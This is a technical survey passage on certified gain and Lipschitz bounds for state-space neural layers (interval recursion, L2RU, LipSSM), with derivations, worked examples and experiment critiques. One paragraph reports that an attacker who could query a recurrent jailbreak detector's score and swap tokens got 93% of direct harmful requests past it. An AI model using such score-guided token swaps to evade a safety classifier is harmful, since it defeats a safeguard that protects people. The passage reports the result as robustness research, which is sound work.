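Neither claim holds in general. A single step is exact, but each step starts from a box that may contain states no input can produce, and the excess accumulates. The recursion ends up adding $|C|\,|A|^{j-1}|B|$ where the exact formula has $|CA^{j-1}B|$. The two agree when no entry is negative, for instance, but cancellation between terms can make them very different. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives a two-state filter with

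$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-0.9&1.8\end{bmatrix}$$

whose inputs vary between 9.95 and 10.05. The eigenvalues of $A$ have size 0.95, and simulated runs settle near 14. The largest eigenvalue of $|A|$ is 2.2, and after 100 steps the computed interval is wider than $10^{33}$. Summing absolute impulse responses shows that the input variation can move the settled output by less than 0.3 in either direction. This exact calculation is also cheap: multiply the row vector $C$ by $A$ once per step, multiply each result by $B$, and add up the absolute values.

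The recursion still gives a valid bound, and Thapliyal tested it on a small classifier of toxic comments with 8 states and 64 tokens per comment. A training penalty held the largest row sum at 0.999, and without it the sum reached 1.091. Thapliyal then measured the share of correctly classified comments whose label provably could not change when the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) were shifted. For shifts of $10^{-4}$ in each coordinate, the share was 59.2% with the penalty and 41.0% without it. For shifts of $10^{-3}$, it was 25.7% with the penalty and 0.3% without it. Some of that difference may come from the recursion, which handles row sums above 1 badly, and computing the exact sum would show how much. The shifts are also tiny, since dropping a letter typically moves a word's embedding by more than $10^{-4}$.

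The proof does not cover the larger recurrent detector that Thapliyal trained for jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful answers out of a language model. When an attacker could query its score and swap tokens, 93% of direct harmful requests got past it. A logistic regression on the average of the token embeddings detected harmful prompts at least as well. This simple probe also has an exact certificate, although Thapliyal presents certification as an advantage it lacks. Because the probe is linear, a perturbation within a box of size $\delta$ changes its score by at most $\delta$ times the sum of its absolute weights. In selective models such as Mamba, a change in the input also changes the recurrence coefficients, so neither the impulse-response sum nor the recursion with a fixed $A$ applies.

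## State-space layers whose gain is fixed before training (L2RU)

L2RU needs no solver at any stage. Its formulas turn any unrestricted numbers into the weights of a state-space model whose gain stays below a chosen limit. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate built it by replacing the linear core of the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), whose formulas guarantee stability but no particular gain.

The model multiplies each input vector by an encoder matrix $E$, passes the result through $r$ layers, and multiplies by a decoder matrix $H$:

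$$y_0=E\,u,\qquad y_i=\mu_i\big(g_i(y_{i-1})\big)+y_{i-1}\quad(i=1,\dots,r),\qquad y=H\,y_r$$

In layer $i$, $g_i$ is an LTI core whose state starts at zero, and $\mu_i$ is a small neural network that acts on each time step separately. The added $y_{i-1}$ is the skip connection. The design assumes that $g_i$ has L2 gain at most $\gamma_i$, that $\mu_i$ has Lipschitz bound $\zeta_i$, and that $\mu_i$ maps zero to zero.

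### From layers to the whole stack

The bound for one layer takes two lines. The core multiplies the norm of its input by at most $\gamma_i$ and the small network by at most $\zeta_i$, and the skip connection adds the input itself:

$$\|y_i\|\le\gamma_i\zeta_i\,\|y_{i-1}\|+\|y_{i-1}\|=(\gamma_i\zeta_i+1)\,\|y_{i-1}\|$$

Chaining the layers gives a gain of at most $\|E\|\,\|H\|\prod_i(\gamma_i\zeta_i+1)$ for the whole model. To hold this at a target $\hat\gamma$, L2RU leaves everything else to the optimizer and rescales the decoder. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $\tilde H$, and the model uses

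$$H=\frac{\hat\gamma}{\|E\|\prod_i(\gamma_i\zeta_i+1)}\cdot\frac{\tilde H}{\|\tilde H\|}$$

The layer bounds $\gamma_i$ and $\zeta_i$ can therefore be trainable too. If one of them grows, the decoder shrinks to compensate.

Massai and colleagues state their theorem for the gain, which compares one input with zero, but the same product is also a Lipschitz bound. The core, encoder, decoder and skip connections are linear, so their gains also bound how much their outputs change between two inputs. The small network is Lipschitz by assumption. Each step of the derivation therefore holds with differences in place of signals. The argument depends on $\mu_i$ actually being Lipschitz, which is less certain for one of the experiments below.

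The skip connections make the product grow quickly with depth. With $\gamma_i\zeta_i=1$ in every layer, three layers give $2^3=8$ and 24 layers give $2^{24}$, about 17 million. For a target of 1 and an encoder of norm 1, the 24-layer decoder has norm $6\times10^{-8}$. Some networks are that sensitive before the decoder, such as one where every layer adds an exact copy of its input, so the signal doubles each time. If every layer instead adds a copy rotated by 90 degrees, $\gamma_i\zeta_i$ is still 1, but the signal grows only by $\sqrt2$ per layer. Over 24 layers it grows by a factor of 4,096, and the certificate is loose by the same factor.

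Training can keep the product small by shrinking the layer bounds. With $\gamma_i\zeta_i=1/r$ in each of $r$ layers, the product never exceeds $e\approx2.72$ at any depth. For 24 layers it is 2.66, but each layer can then change its input by at most about 4% of the input's norm. The nonlinear tests described below avoid the problem by using two or three layers. LipSSM, by Yoshino and colleagues, tightens the bound by passing information from each layer to the next.

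### A dense core that reaches almost every system

The harder task is to write down a core that always has gain below $\gamma$. The bounded real lemma, the matrix inequality from the first section, tests a given core, and L2RU's dense core comes from solving it in reverse. Moving the output terms to one side turns the lemma into

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}P-A^{\top}PA&-A^{\top}PB\\-B^{\top}PA&\gamma^2I-B^{\top}PB\end{bmatrix}\succ\begin{bmatrix}C^{\top}\\D^{\top}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}C&D\end{bmatrix}$$

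For a state $x$ and an input $u$, the matrix $F$ gives the energy supplied in one step minus the rise in stored energy, which is the energy left for the output. The right side is the output's actual energy. The usual procedure fixes $A$ and $B$ and searches for $P$, but Massai and colleagues choose $F$ first and then solve for $A$, $B$ and $P$. The construction takes four steps, shown here for a single state with $\gamma=10$.

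1. Choose $C$ and $D$ freely and add any positive definite matrix to the right side to get $F$. With $C=0.9$ and $D=0$, one possible result is $F_{11}=1.9$, $F_{12}=-9$ and $F_{22}=90$.
2. Rescale so that the lower-right block $F_{22}$ has norm $\gamma^2\sigma(\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a free number. This leaves room for $B^{\top}PB$, which must be positive. In the example, $\sigma(\alpha)=0.9$.
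3. Compute $K=F_{12}(\gamma^2I-F_{22})^{-1}F_{12}^{\top}$, which equals $A^{\top}PA$, and then $P=F_{11}+K$. Here $K=81/10=8.1$ and $P=10$.
4. Factor $P=L_PL_P^{\top}$ and $K=L_KL_K^{\top}$, choose any rotation $Q$, and set $A=L_P^{-\top}QL_K^{\top}$ and $B=-P^{-1}A^{-\top}F_{12}$. Here $A=\sqrt{8.1/10}=0.9$ and $B=1$.

The result is the running example with its output multiplied by 0.9, so its gain is 9, below the limit of 10. Raising $C$ to 1 makes the added matrix singular and the gain exactly 10. The construction can come arbitrarily close to that case.

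The system is stable without a separate condition because $F_{11}$ is positive definite, which makes $K$ smaller than $P$, so the stored energy falls at each step without input. Once $P$ and $K$ are known, the remaining freedom is the rotation $Q$, which largely determines how the modes of the system oscillate. $Q$ is computed from a free matrix through the Cayley transform, which turns any skew-symmetric matrix into a rotation.

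This core is complete in the sense of the first section, except for systems in which $A$ or $B$ is singular, which form a set of measure zero. Any other system with gain below $\gamma$ has some $P$, hence some $F$, hence some choice of free parameters that produces it. But the core must have as many inputs as states, because step 3 recovers $A^{\top}PA$ from the other two blocks, which works only if $B$ is invertible. The paper also gives the core the same number of outputs.

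The resulting $A$ is dense. Massai and colleagues run this core in a loop, one time step at a time. According to its PyPI page, their *neural-ssm* package offers parallel scan for all its cores, but this speeds up a dense matrix less than a diagonal one.

### A diagonal core that is faster but incomplete

For speed, the latest version of L2RU adds a core with a diagonal $A$. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*. It uses the LRU's type of formula for each eigenvalue,

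$$\lambda_j=\exp\!\big(-e^{\nu_j}+i\,e^{\theta_j}\big)$$

so $|\lambda_j|<1$ for any $\nu_j$. It then fixes the certificate instead of searching for it: $P$ is diagonal with entries $|\lambda_j|^2+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. What remains is to choose $B$, $C$ and $D$ so that the lemma holds. For this purpose an equivalent form is convenient:

$$\begin{bmatrix}W&Y\\Y^{*}&Z\end{bmatrix}\succ0,\qquad W=\begin{bmatrix}P&PA\\A^{*}P&P\end{bmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{bmatrix}PB&0\\0&C^{*}\end{bmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{bmatrix}\gamma I&D^{\top}\\D&\gamma I\end{bmatrix}$$

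The star denotes the conjugate transpose. $W$ is positive definite because every $|\lambda_j|$ is below 1, and $Z$ is positive definite as long as $\|D\|<\gamma$. The inequality can then fail only if $Y$, which holds the input and output weights, is too large. So the formulas take arbitrary numbers for $Y$ and divide them all by one factor large enough for the inequality to hold.

This works for any number of inputs, states and outputs, and the time steps can be processed in parallel. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. For a system with several states, the best certificate is usually a full matrix, so requiring a diagonal one that depends only on $A$ excludes some systems whose gain is below $\gamma$. Dividing everything in $Y$ by a common factor restricts the layer further, since one oversized weight shrinks all the others.

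Zakwan and colleagues note that the core can still have a gain very close to the limit, particularly when $\epsilon$ is small. This is less reassuring than it sounds. In their formulas,

$$D=\frac{\gamma}{\|\tilde D\|+\epsilon}\,\tilde D$$

where $\tilde D$ is free, so a small $\epsilon$ puts the norm of $D$ just below $\gamma$. $D$ is the part of the core without memory. For a core with one input and one output, a single spike of size 1 has norm 1, so the squares of all the responses it causes can add up to at most $\gamma^2$. If $D=0.999\gamma$, everything that the core remembers of the spike has a norm of at most $0.045\gamma$. The gain is then close to the limit because the core passes its input straight through. To make real use of the recurrence, training has to bring $\tilde D$ down to about the size of $\epsilon$.

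### What long memory costs

A one-state core with pole (eigenvalue) $\lambda$ and no direct path $D$ has gain $|CB|/(1-|\lambda|)$, which is $200\,|CB|$ at $\lambda=0.995$. With a gain limit of 3, the product of the input and output weights can be at most 0.015. A spike of size 1 then produces an output of at most 0.015, which decays by half a percent per step, and the whole response has a norm of at most 0.15. A constant input of 1 can drive the output up to 3. The weights have to be small because the bound must hold for that constant input, even if it never occurs in the data.

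A layer with a bounded gain can still have a strong memory of a single event, though. A shift register, which stores the last $k$ inputs and returns the oldest, reproduces every input at full strength $k$ steps later with a gain of exactly 1. It needs $k$ states for each channel. Its state matrix has only zero eigenvalues and cannot be diagonalized, so the diagonal core can only approximate it. The gain bound does restrict memory by slow decay, in which a single state accumulates past inputs. A few states with eigenvalues near 1 provide this kind of memory.

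Because training has difficulty finding such eigenvalues, Massai and colleagues set them at the start. For the dense core, they set the free matrices (except the one that determines $Q$) to the identity and make the added positive definite term vanish, which gives

$$A_0=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma(\alpha)}{3-\sigma(\alpha)}}\;Q$$

Every eigenvalue of a rotation has modulus 1, so all eigenvalues of $A_0$ have the modulus under the root. This modulus is 0.985 at $\sigma(\alpha)=0.98$ and approaches 1 as $\sigma(\alpha)$ does.

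The formulas keep the gain bounded despite this memory by making the input weights small. At the same starting point, they give $C=I$, $D=0.57\gamma I$ and a $B$ of norm only $0.017\gamma$. The direct path and the recurrence together amplify signals of every frequency by the same factor, $0.58\gamma$. Training therefore starts with a core that uses more than half of the allowed gain and a memory that loses 1.5% per step.

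One number, $\alpha$, sets the decay rate for all modes, so this starting point has a single time scale. In the diagonal core, each eigenvalue has its own modulus and phase, so a designer can spread the time scales over a range.

### Four tests of the two cores

Massai and colleagues compared the cores three times on linear targets and once inside a full model. In the first test, both cores learned to imitate a linear system of gain 3. The dense core was more accurate and used more of its allowed gain, as expected if it can represent nearly every system with gain below the limit.

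The second test measured run time against sequence length. The diagonal core was faster on long sequences, where parallel scan saves the most time. With many states and sequences of moderate length, the dense loop stayed competitive, because parallel scan does not reduce the time needed to compute the weights from the free parameters or to move data during the backward pass, and both grow with the state size.

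For the long-memory test, each target had 16 states, a fixed gain of 3, and eigenvalues with the same modulus, set between 0.9 and 0.995. The learned cores had only 8 states and a gain limit of 3. Each result averages 12 runs, from four targets and three random seeds. Massai and colleagues divided the error by the power of the target's output, because changing the modulus also changes the output's typical size. Random initialization made the dense core much less accurate at long memory. In one example, its response died out quickly while the target's persisted. With the long-memory initialization, the dense core was the more accurate of the two overall. The diagonal core depended less on its initialization and performed better on the slowest targets.

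The sequences in this test had only 64 steps. A mode with modulus 0.995 takes about 200 steps to fall to 37% of its size, and after 64 steps it has lost only 27%. The test therefore shows that a good initialization helps a core learn slow decay from short sequences. It doesn't show whether the learned core predicts well over hundreds of steps, where a small error in the modulus would matter much more.

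The fourth test used the Cascaded Tanks benchmark, recorded from two connected water tanks, one of which can overflow. The benchmark has one recording for training and another for testing, and the errors exclude the first 50 samples. Both models had three layers of width 8 and a trainable gain limit that started at 1. Massai and colleagues matched the parameter counts by giving the dense core 8 states and the diagonal core 7.

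| Core | Parameters | Test error (RMSE) | Training time | Learned limit $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,358 | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 83 s | 1.30 |
| Diagonal | 1,385 | 0.430 ± 0.140 | 13 s | 1.90 |

These errors would place the dense model about 6th and the diagonal one about 16th among the published results for the benchmark, which is good for models of this size that train in under two minutes. The difference in error between the cores is less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure is an average of four runs and the gap of 0.114 is smaller than the spread of the diagonal core's results. The diagonal core clearly trains faster, by a factor of 6.5.

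On this task, the diagonal model also ended with a higher limit and a worse fit than the model with the dense core. Because the limit was trainable, the experiment does not show how much a guarantee reduces accuracy. Measuring that would require a series of models with the limit fixed at several values, and one with no limit.

### Gated blocks and the Lipschitz assumption

In the tank model, the small networks $\mu_i$ are gated linear units (GLUs). A GLU computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through a sigmoid, and multiplies the two. In the simplest case, it takes two numbers and returns

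$$\mathrm{GLU}(a,b)=a\,\sigma(b)$$

The gated product is never larger in size than $|a|$, so its gain is at most 1, but it has no Lipschitz bound. Moving $b$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $0.23a$, which is 231 when $a$ is 1,000, and $a$ can be arbitrarily large. *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures via Rademacher contraction* (2024) therefore assumes that all inputs stay below $K$ in size, which gives the gated product a Lipschitz bound of $\sqrt2\,(K+1)$, or 15.6 for $K=10$. SwiGLU, a variant common in language models, has the same problem. According to *Hista and Numca* (2026), its Jacobian is bounded on any compact set but not on the whole space.

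A plain GLU therefore violates L2RU's assumption about $\mu_i$. It maps zero to zero and has a finite gain, so if the designer uses that gain in place of $\zeta_i$, the product formula still bounds the gain of the whole model. However, the Lipschitz bound fails, and so does any certified radius based on it.

The experiment may well have used a version of the GLU that meets the assumption. The PyPI documentation lists the plain GLU and a Lipschitz-bounded one, LGLU, as separate options, and describes a prescribed bound only for models with a Lipschitz-bounded nonlinearity such as LGLU. The description of the experiment mentions only GLU. The learned limits of 1.30 and 1.90 are Lipschitz bounds only if this means LGLU. The errors and training times are valid either way, but anyone reusing the model for its guarantee should choose LGLU.

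### Models connected in a loop

L2RU was designed for systems with feedback. One use is to model a physical system made of several parts, with a separate learned model for each part and the models exchanging signals in the same pattern as the parts do. Massai, Saccani and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained learning of networked nonlinear systems via free parametrization*, point out that a network of models with bounded gains can still have an unbounded gain. They write the connections as $u=My+d$, where $u$ and $y$ collect the inputs and outputs of all the models, the matrix $M$ describes how the models are connected, and $d$ is an outside signal.

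To certify the network, they multiply the energy account of each model by a positive weight and add up the accounts. The network has an incremental gain of at most $\gamma_M$ if the total supply, with the wiring substituted in, never exceeds $\gamma_M^2|\Delta d|^2-|\Delta y|^2$. Take three models in a ring, each of which feeds the next with strength 1. The total works out for some finite $\gamma_M$ exactly when weights exist with

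$$\alpha_1\gamma_1^2<\alpha_3,\qquad \alpha_2\gamma_2^2<\alpha_1,\qquad \alpha_3\gamma_3^2<\alpha_2$$

Multiplying the three inequalities shows that such weights exist only if $\gamma_1\gamma_2\gamma_3<1$, and the converse also holds. This is the small-gain theorem for a ring. Massai, Saccani and colleagues set the gains with a formula that satisfies this condition for any values of the free numbers. Their framework requires incremental gains, which L2RU provides because its bound is also a Lipschitz bound.

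*Free Parametrization of ℒ2-bounded State Space Models* (Massai and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) presented the first version of L2RU, which had only the dense core. The test system was a ring of three simulated tanks that drained into one another, with a pump returning water from the third to the first. A model of three two-layer L2RUs, with 7,000 parameters in total, predicted about as well as a version built from recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), an older certified design with a nonlinearity inside the feedback loop, and better than a standard recurrent network. The L2RU model trained in 12 minutes on a laptop chip, while the REN version took 30. Over ten runs, initializing the eigenvalues at modulus 0.988 for long memory gave clearly lower errors than random initialization.

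### L2RU as a controller

In June 2026 Zakwan and colleagues used L2RU to control a machine instead of modelling one. The controller reads the machine's state and returns commands that change that state, forming a feedback loop. If the machine has gain $\hat\gamma$, they set the controller's gain limit to $\gamma=1/(\hat\gamma+\varepsilon)$ with a small $\varepsilon>0$. The product of the two gains is then below 1, so the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable.

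Stability no longer depends on training. An engineer can simulate the loop, choose any differentiable loss, and adjust the controller by ordinary gradient descent. The loop is stable at every update, including the early ones, when the controller still performs badly. The engineer does need a proven upper bound on the machine's gain, which Zakwan and colleagues point out cannot be obtained from simulations.

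In the L2RU example, four wheeled robots have to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. A single controller observes all the robots and commands each one. It has three layers of width 12 with 11 states per layer, a shape that the square dense core does not allow. The loss function adds up the distance to the goals, the effort, and penalties for coming close to an obstacle or another robot. In the simulations shown, all four robots reach their goals, and no two come within 0.165 m of each other, the distance that counts as a collision.

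The guarantee is harder to accept. Zakwan and colleagues report a gain of 18.573 for a robot, from a semidefinite program, but their model of the robot, written out one coordinate at a time, is

$$p(t+1)=p(t)+\tau\,v(t)\cos\theta(t),\qquad q(t+1)=q(t)+\tau\,v(t)\sin\theta(t),\qquad \theta(t+1)=\theta(t)+\tau\,\omega(t)$$

where $p$ and $q$ give the position, $\theta$ is the heading, $\tau$ is the time step, and the commands are the speed $v$ and the turning rate $\omega$. This robot adds up its commands and never forgets them. A command of $v=1$ for a single step moves it by a distance $\tau$, and it stays there. The input has norm 1, while the norm of the output after $T$ steps is about $\tau\sqrt T$, which grows without limit. Such a system has no finite gain.

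If the robot faces along the first axis and a controller sets its speed to 0.01 times its position on that axis, the robot drives away from the origin forever at increasing speed, even though this gain is far below the permitted 0.054. Lowering the limit would not help, because even the weakest feedback of this sign drives the robot away. The small-gain theorem therefore does not guarantee stability for the robot's equations as printed.

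The figure of 18.573 may be for a robot that already has a simple stabilizing controller, which would have a finite gain. Zakwan and colleagues mention a method of this type, performance boosting, which starts from a machine that another controller has stabilized and describes all the additional controllers that keep it stable. A gain bound on the learned part is then needed only to allow for errors in the model of the machine. The paper also makes a numerical slip by setting the controller's limit to $1/(18.57+0.001)$, which is slightly more than $1/18.573$, so the product of the gains is 1.0001. A larger $\varepsilon$ would correct this.

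Even with a valid gain, the theorem would cover only the stability of the loop. The robots avoid collisions because training penalized collisions, and there is no proof that they will avoid them from other starting positions. Zakwan and colleagues also conclude from the robots' success at the task that the tight limit on the controller caused no appreciable loss of expressive power, but they did not compare the controller with one that has no limit or with a REN.

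The diagonal core also loses its main advantage on the robot task. Parallel scan speeds up training only if the whole loop can be computed in parallel, as it can when the controlled system is linear or is itself a state-space model. The equations for wheeled robots are nonlinear, so the simulation has to run step by step. Massai and colleagues therefore suggest the dense core for nonlinear systems, where its slower loop adds little time and its tighter use of the allowed gain may be worthwhile.

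## One bound for a whole stack of state-space layers (LipSSM)

L2RU's product of layer bounds ignores how the layers fit together. Take two layers that only multiply their input by a diagonal matrix:

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ each have norm 1, so the product rule gives a bound of 1. But $W_2W_1=0.1\,I$, so together they shrink every input tenfold. The bound is loose because $W_2$ shrinks the coordinate that $W_1$ passes at full strength, while the product rule uses only the size of each matrix's largest stretch, not its direction.

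This looseness reduces accuracy during training. Suppose a designer wants a bound of 0.1. These two layers meet it, but they fail a product rule because their norms multiply to 1. If training scales the pair down until that product is 0.1, the stack multiplies its input by 0.01, a tenth of the sensitivity the designer allowed.

LipSSM, which Yoshino, Uchida, Matsumoto and Yatabe published in September 2026, passes a matrix from each layer to the next instead of a number.

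### A weight matrix between layers

The method measures the signal between two layers with a weighted norm,

$$\|y\|_Q^2=\sum_t y(t)^{\top}Q\,y(t)$$

where $Q$ is a positive definite matrix. In the example, take $Q=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$. The layer $W_2$ turns a difference $(a,b)$ into $(0.1a,\,b)$, whose squared length is $0.01a^2+b^2$, exactly the weighted square of $(a,b)$. The layer $W_1$ turns an input difference $(p,q)$ into $(p,\,0.1q)$, whose weighted square is $0.01p^2+0.01q^2$. Chaining the two gives a bound of 0.1, which is the true value. A ReLU between the layers changes nothing, because it can only shrink the difference in each coordinate and $Q$ is diagonal.

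For a longer stack, layer $l$ has to satisfy

$$\|\Delta y_l\|_{Q_l}\le\|\Delta y_{l-1}\|_{Q_{l-1}}$$

with the matrix $Q_{l-1}$ that the layer before it used for its output. The intermediate terms cancel along the chain. With $Q_0=\rho^2I$ at the input and $Q_L=I$ at the output, the whole stack has a Lipschitz bound of $\rho$, and no single layer needs a small norm.

The weight matrix need not be diagonal. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, fit a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ with two tanh neurons:

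$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$$

The input weights and the output weights both have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product rule gives 2. But when $x$ moves, both neurons move in the same direction, each by no more than $x$ did, and the output is their difference. The true constant is therefore at most 1. The matrix

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

captures this, since the weighted square of $(a,b)$ is $(a-b)^2$. (It is only positive semidefinite, but that is enough for the argument.)

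A network of this kind whose two layers each have norm 1 cannot fit the cosine, however many neurons it has. Neurons whose input and output weights have the same sign produce the rising slopes, and the others produce the falling ones. The absolute values of the weight products add up to at most 1, so the steepest rise and the steepest fall can also add up to at most 1, but the cosine needs a slope of 1 in each direction.

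### LipKernel and finite memory

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, built this kind of coupling into ordinary feedforward networks by letting neighbouring layers share free parameters. Their formulas can produce all the networks that pass the LipSDP test, and only those. A network can keep a bound of 1 even when the product of its layers' norms exceeds 1. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, apply a related idea to networks that are already trained. They solve a small problem for each layer and pass information to the next through a "messenger matrix". The computation grows only linearly with depth.

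LipKernel, from which LipSSM grew, applies the coupling to convolutional networks. A convolution can be written as a recurrence whose state stores the last $r$ inputs. The matrix $A$ shifts these inputs by one place and $B$ inserts the newest, so both stay fixed, and training changes only $C$ and $D$, which hold the kernel. Since $A^r=0$, an input has no effect after $r$ steps. This simplifies the certificate, because the matrix $P$ of the storage function comes from a sum with finitely many terms.

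Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the coupling in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* by classifying heartbeats into five types. An unconstrained network reached 94.9% accuracy with a certified bound of 147. Penalizing large weights lowered the bound to 45.7 and the accuracy to 92.4%. A network with the built-in certificate had almost the same bound, 45.3, but an accuracy of 94.7%. The largest sensitivity found when testing this network was 15.1, so its certified bound could be up to three times too high.

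On handwritten digits with a bound of 1, LipKernel reached 96.6% accuracy, against 94.6% for a network whose layers are orthogonal and therefore have norm 1. LipKernel's measured sensitivity was 0.952, so its certified bound was nearly tight. The layers of Wang and Manchester were slightly more accurate, at 97.3%, but LipKernel ran 100 to 1,000 times faster after training because it needs no Fourier transforms. When Pauli and colleagues relaxed the bound to 4, LipKernel and the orthogonal network were almost equally accurate (98.9% and 98.8%), and LipKernel was less robust to strong attacks. LipKernel's extra freedom over orthogonal layers seems to matter most when the bound is small.

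### How LipSSM builds a layer

LipSSM makes $A$ and $B$ trainable too, so old inputs can fade slowly instead of vanishing after a fixed number of steps. For layers of the plain form $y(t)=\sigma(Cx(t)+Du(t))$, Yoshino and colleagues start from the inequality that Pauli and colleagues had used to bound trained convolutional networks:

$$\begin{bmatrix}P-A^{\top}PA&-A^{\top}PB&-C^{\top}V\\-B^{\top}PA&Q_{\text{prev}}-B^{\top}PB&-D^{\top}V\\-VC&-VD&2V-Q\end{bmatrix}\succeq0$$

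Here $P$ defines the stored energy, $Q_{\text{prev}}$ comes from the previous layer, $Q$ goes to the next layer, and the diagonal matrix $V$ holds the multipliers of the slope inequality. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the differences $(\Delta x,\Delta u,\Delta y)$ shows that, in one step, the rise in stored energy plus $\Delta y^{\top}Q\,\Delta y$ is at most $\Delta u^{\top}Q_{\text{prev}}\,\Delta u$. Summing this inequality over time gives the condition required for the chain of layers.

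The task is to find formulas that satisfy the inequality for any values of the free numbers. Yoshino and colleagues first remove the activation. Provided that $2V-Q$ is positive definite, the inequality is equivalent to an energy account for the linear core alone, in which the output before the activation has the weight

$$W=V(2V-Q)^{-1}V$$

If $Q$ is diagonal, choosing $V=Q$ gives $W=Q$, so the activation does not loosen the bound. Otherwise $V$ cannot equal $Q$, because $V$ must be diagonal, and $W$ exceeds $Q$ by $(V-Q)(2V-Q)^{-1}(V-Q)$. This excess arises because the bound must hold for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1.

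They then rescale the state, the input and the output by the square roots of their weights. In the new units, the four matrices of the core form one block matrix:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}P^{1/2}AP^{-1/2}&P^{1/2}BQ_{\text{prev}}^{-1/2}\\W^{1/2}CP^{-1/2}&W^{1/2}DQ_{\text{prev}}^{-1/2}\end{bmatrix}$$

The energy account holds exactly when $M$ has spectral norm at most 1, that is, when one step never lengthens the combined vector of state and input. The running example, $x(t+1)=0.9x(t)+u(t)$ with $y=x$, shows this in numbers. With $P=10$, an input weight of $10^2$ and $W=1$,

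$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&0.316\\0.316&0\end{bmatrix}$$

This symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 1 and $-0.1$, so its norm is exactly 1, as expected for a system whose gain is exactly 10.

A generalized Cayley transform produces such matrices from unrestricted numbers:

$$M=(I+K+Y)^{-1}(I-K-Y)$$

The matrix $K=\Psi-\Psi^{\top}$ is skew-symmetric, $Y=\Phi\Phi^{\top}$ is positive semidefinite, and training adjusts $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ freely. With $Y=0$ this is the Cayley transform that L2RU uses for its rotations. To see why the norm never exceeds 1, write $H=K+Y$. For any vector $z$,

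$$|(I+H)z|^2-|(I-H)z|^2=4z^{\top}Hz=4z^{\top}Yz\ge0$$

because the skew-symmetric part contributes nothing. Since $M$ maps $(I+H)z$ to $(I-H)z$, it never lengthens a vector. Conversely, almost every matrix with norm at most 1 comes from some $K$ and $Y$. The exceptions have an eigenvalue of exactly $-1$.

Undoing the rescaling recovers the weights that the model runs with:

$$\begin{bmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}P^{-1/2}&0\\0&W^{-1/2}\end{bmatrix}M\begin{bmatrix}P^{1/2}&0\\0&Q_{\text{prev}}^{1/2}\end{bmatrix}$$

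In the example this returns $A=0.9$ and $B=C=1$. The matrix $P$ is also a free parameter in LipSSM, but it doesn't affect what the model can represent. It cancels in every product $CA^{j-1}B$, so changing it only changes the coordinates of the state. At most it affects training.

### What the construction leaves out

The formulas for $Q$ are narrower than they need to be. For every layer except the last, Yoshino and colleagues set

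$$Q=V^{1/2}R^{\top}R\,V^{1/2}$$

with a matrix $R$ of norm at most 1, from a second Cayley transform. This keeps $Q$ below $V$, although the inequality would allow anything below $2V$. With a single channel nothing is lost, nor with a diagonal $Q$. But the cosine network needs $V=I$ and a $Q$ with an eigenvalue of 2. Under the LipSSM restriction, the best provable bound for that network rises from 1 to $\sqrt2$. LipKernel's formulas contain an extra factor of $\sqrt2$ that avoids the problem, and the same factor would probably fix LipSSM.

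A second limit comes from the method itself, because $Q$ does not change with time and so can distinguish channels but not frequencies. Consider a layer that outputs the average of its current and previous inputs, followed by one that outputs half their difference. Each has gain 1, since a constant signal passes unchanged through the first and an alternating signal through the second. Together, without an activation, they compute $(u(t)-u(t-2))/4$, whose gain is 0.5. Both layers have one channel, so $Q$ is a single number. It can only divide the allowed gain between the layers, and the certified bound stays at 1. State-space layers often act as filters, so their bounds may often be loose in this way.

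### A search for the worst case

Yoshino and colleagues first tested whether the bound holds and whether a model can reach it. They set the bound to 1 and optimized the input and weights together for 100 steps to maximize the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. The models had 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and states of size 4 to 32. The researchers ran each combination from 100 random starts, using sequences of 32 steps.

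No run exceeded 1, as the theorem requires. The lowest value, 0.9960, came from the deepest models with the largest states. Yoshino and colleagues conclude that the parametrization gives tight bounds without margin. That holds for the class of models, because some choice of weights comes very close to the bound even with eight layers. But the search was free to pick the weights, so the result does not show that the bound is tight for a model trained on data.

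The search also cannot show that passing $Q$ between layers helps. A stack in which every layer copies a positive signal has sensitivity 1, and the product rule also certifies that value. It would be more informative to train a model, freeze its weights, search over inputs alone, and compare the result with both the LipSSM bound and the product of the layer bounds.

### Learning a system with fading memory

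The second experiment did involve training. The target was

$$x(t)=\alpha\,x(t-1)+u(t),\qquad y(t)=\tanh(x(t))$$

with random Gaussian inputs, sequences of 100 steps, and $\alpha$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. LipSSM and LipKernel each had two layers with arctan activations and a prescribed bound of 10. LipSSM had two states per layer. The errors below are fractions of the output's power, and the last two columns give the target's sensitivity and the largest value measured in the trained LipSSM.

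| $\alpha$ | LipKernel, kernel 3 | Kernel 7 | Kernel 11 | LipSSM | Target sensitivity | LipSSM sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.129 | 0.309 | 0.0005 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.175 | 0.365 | 0.0006 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.430 | 0.554 | 0.0031 | 10 | 6.0 |

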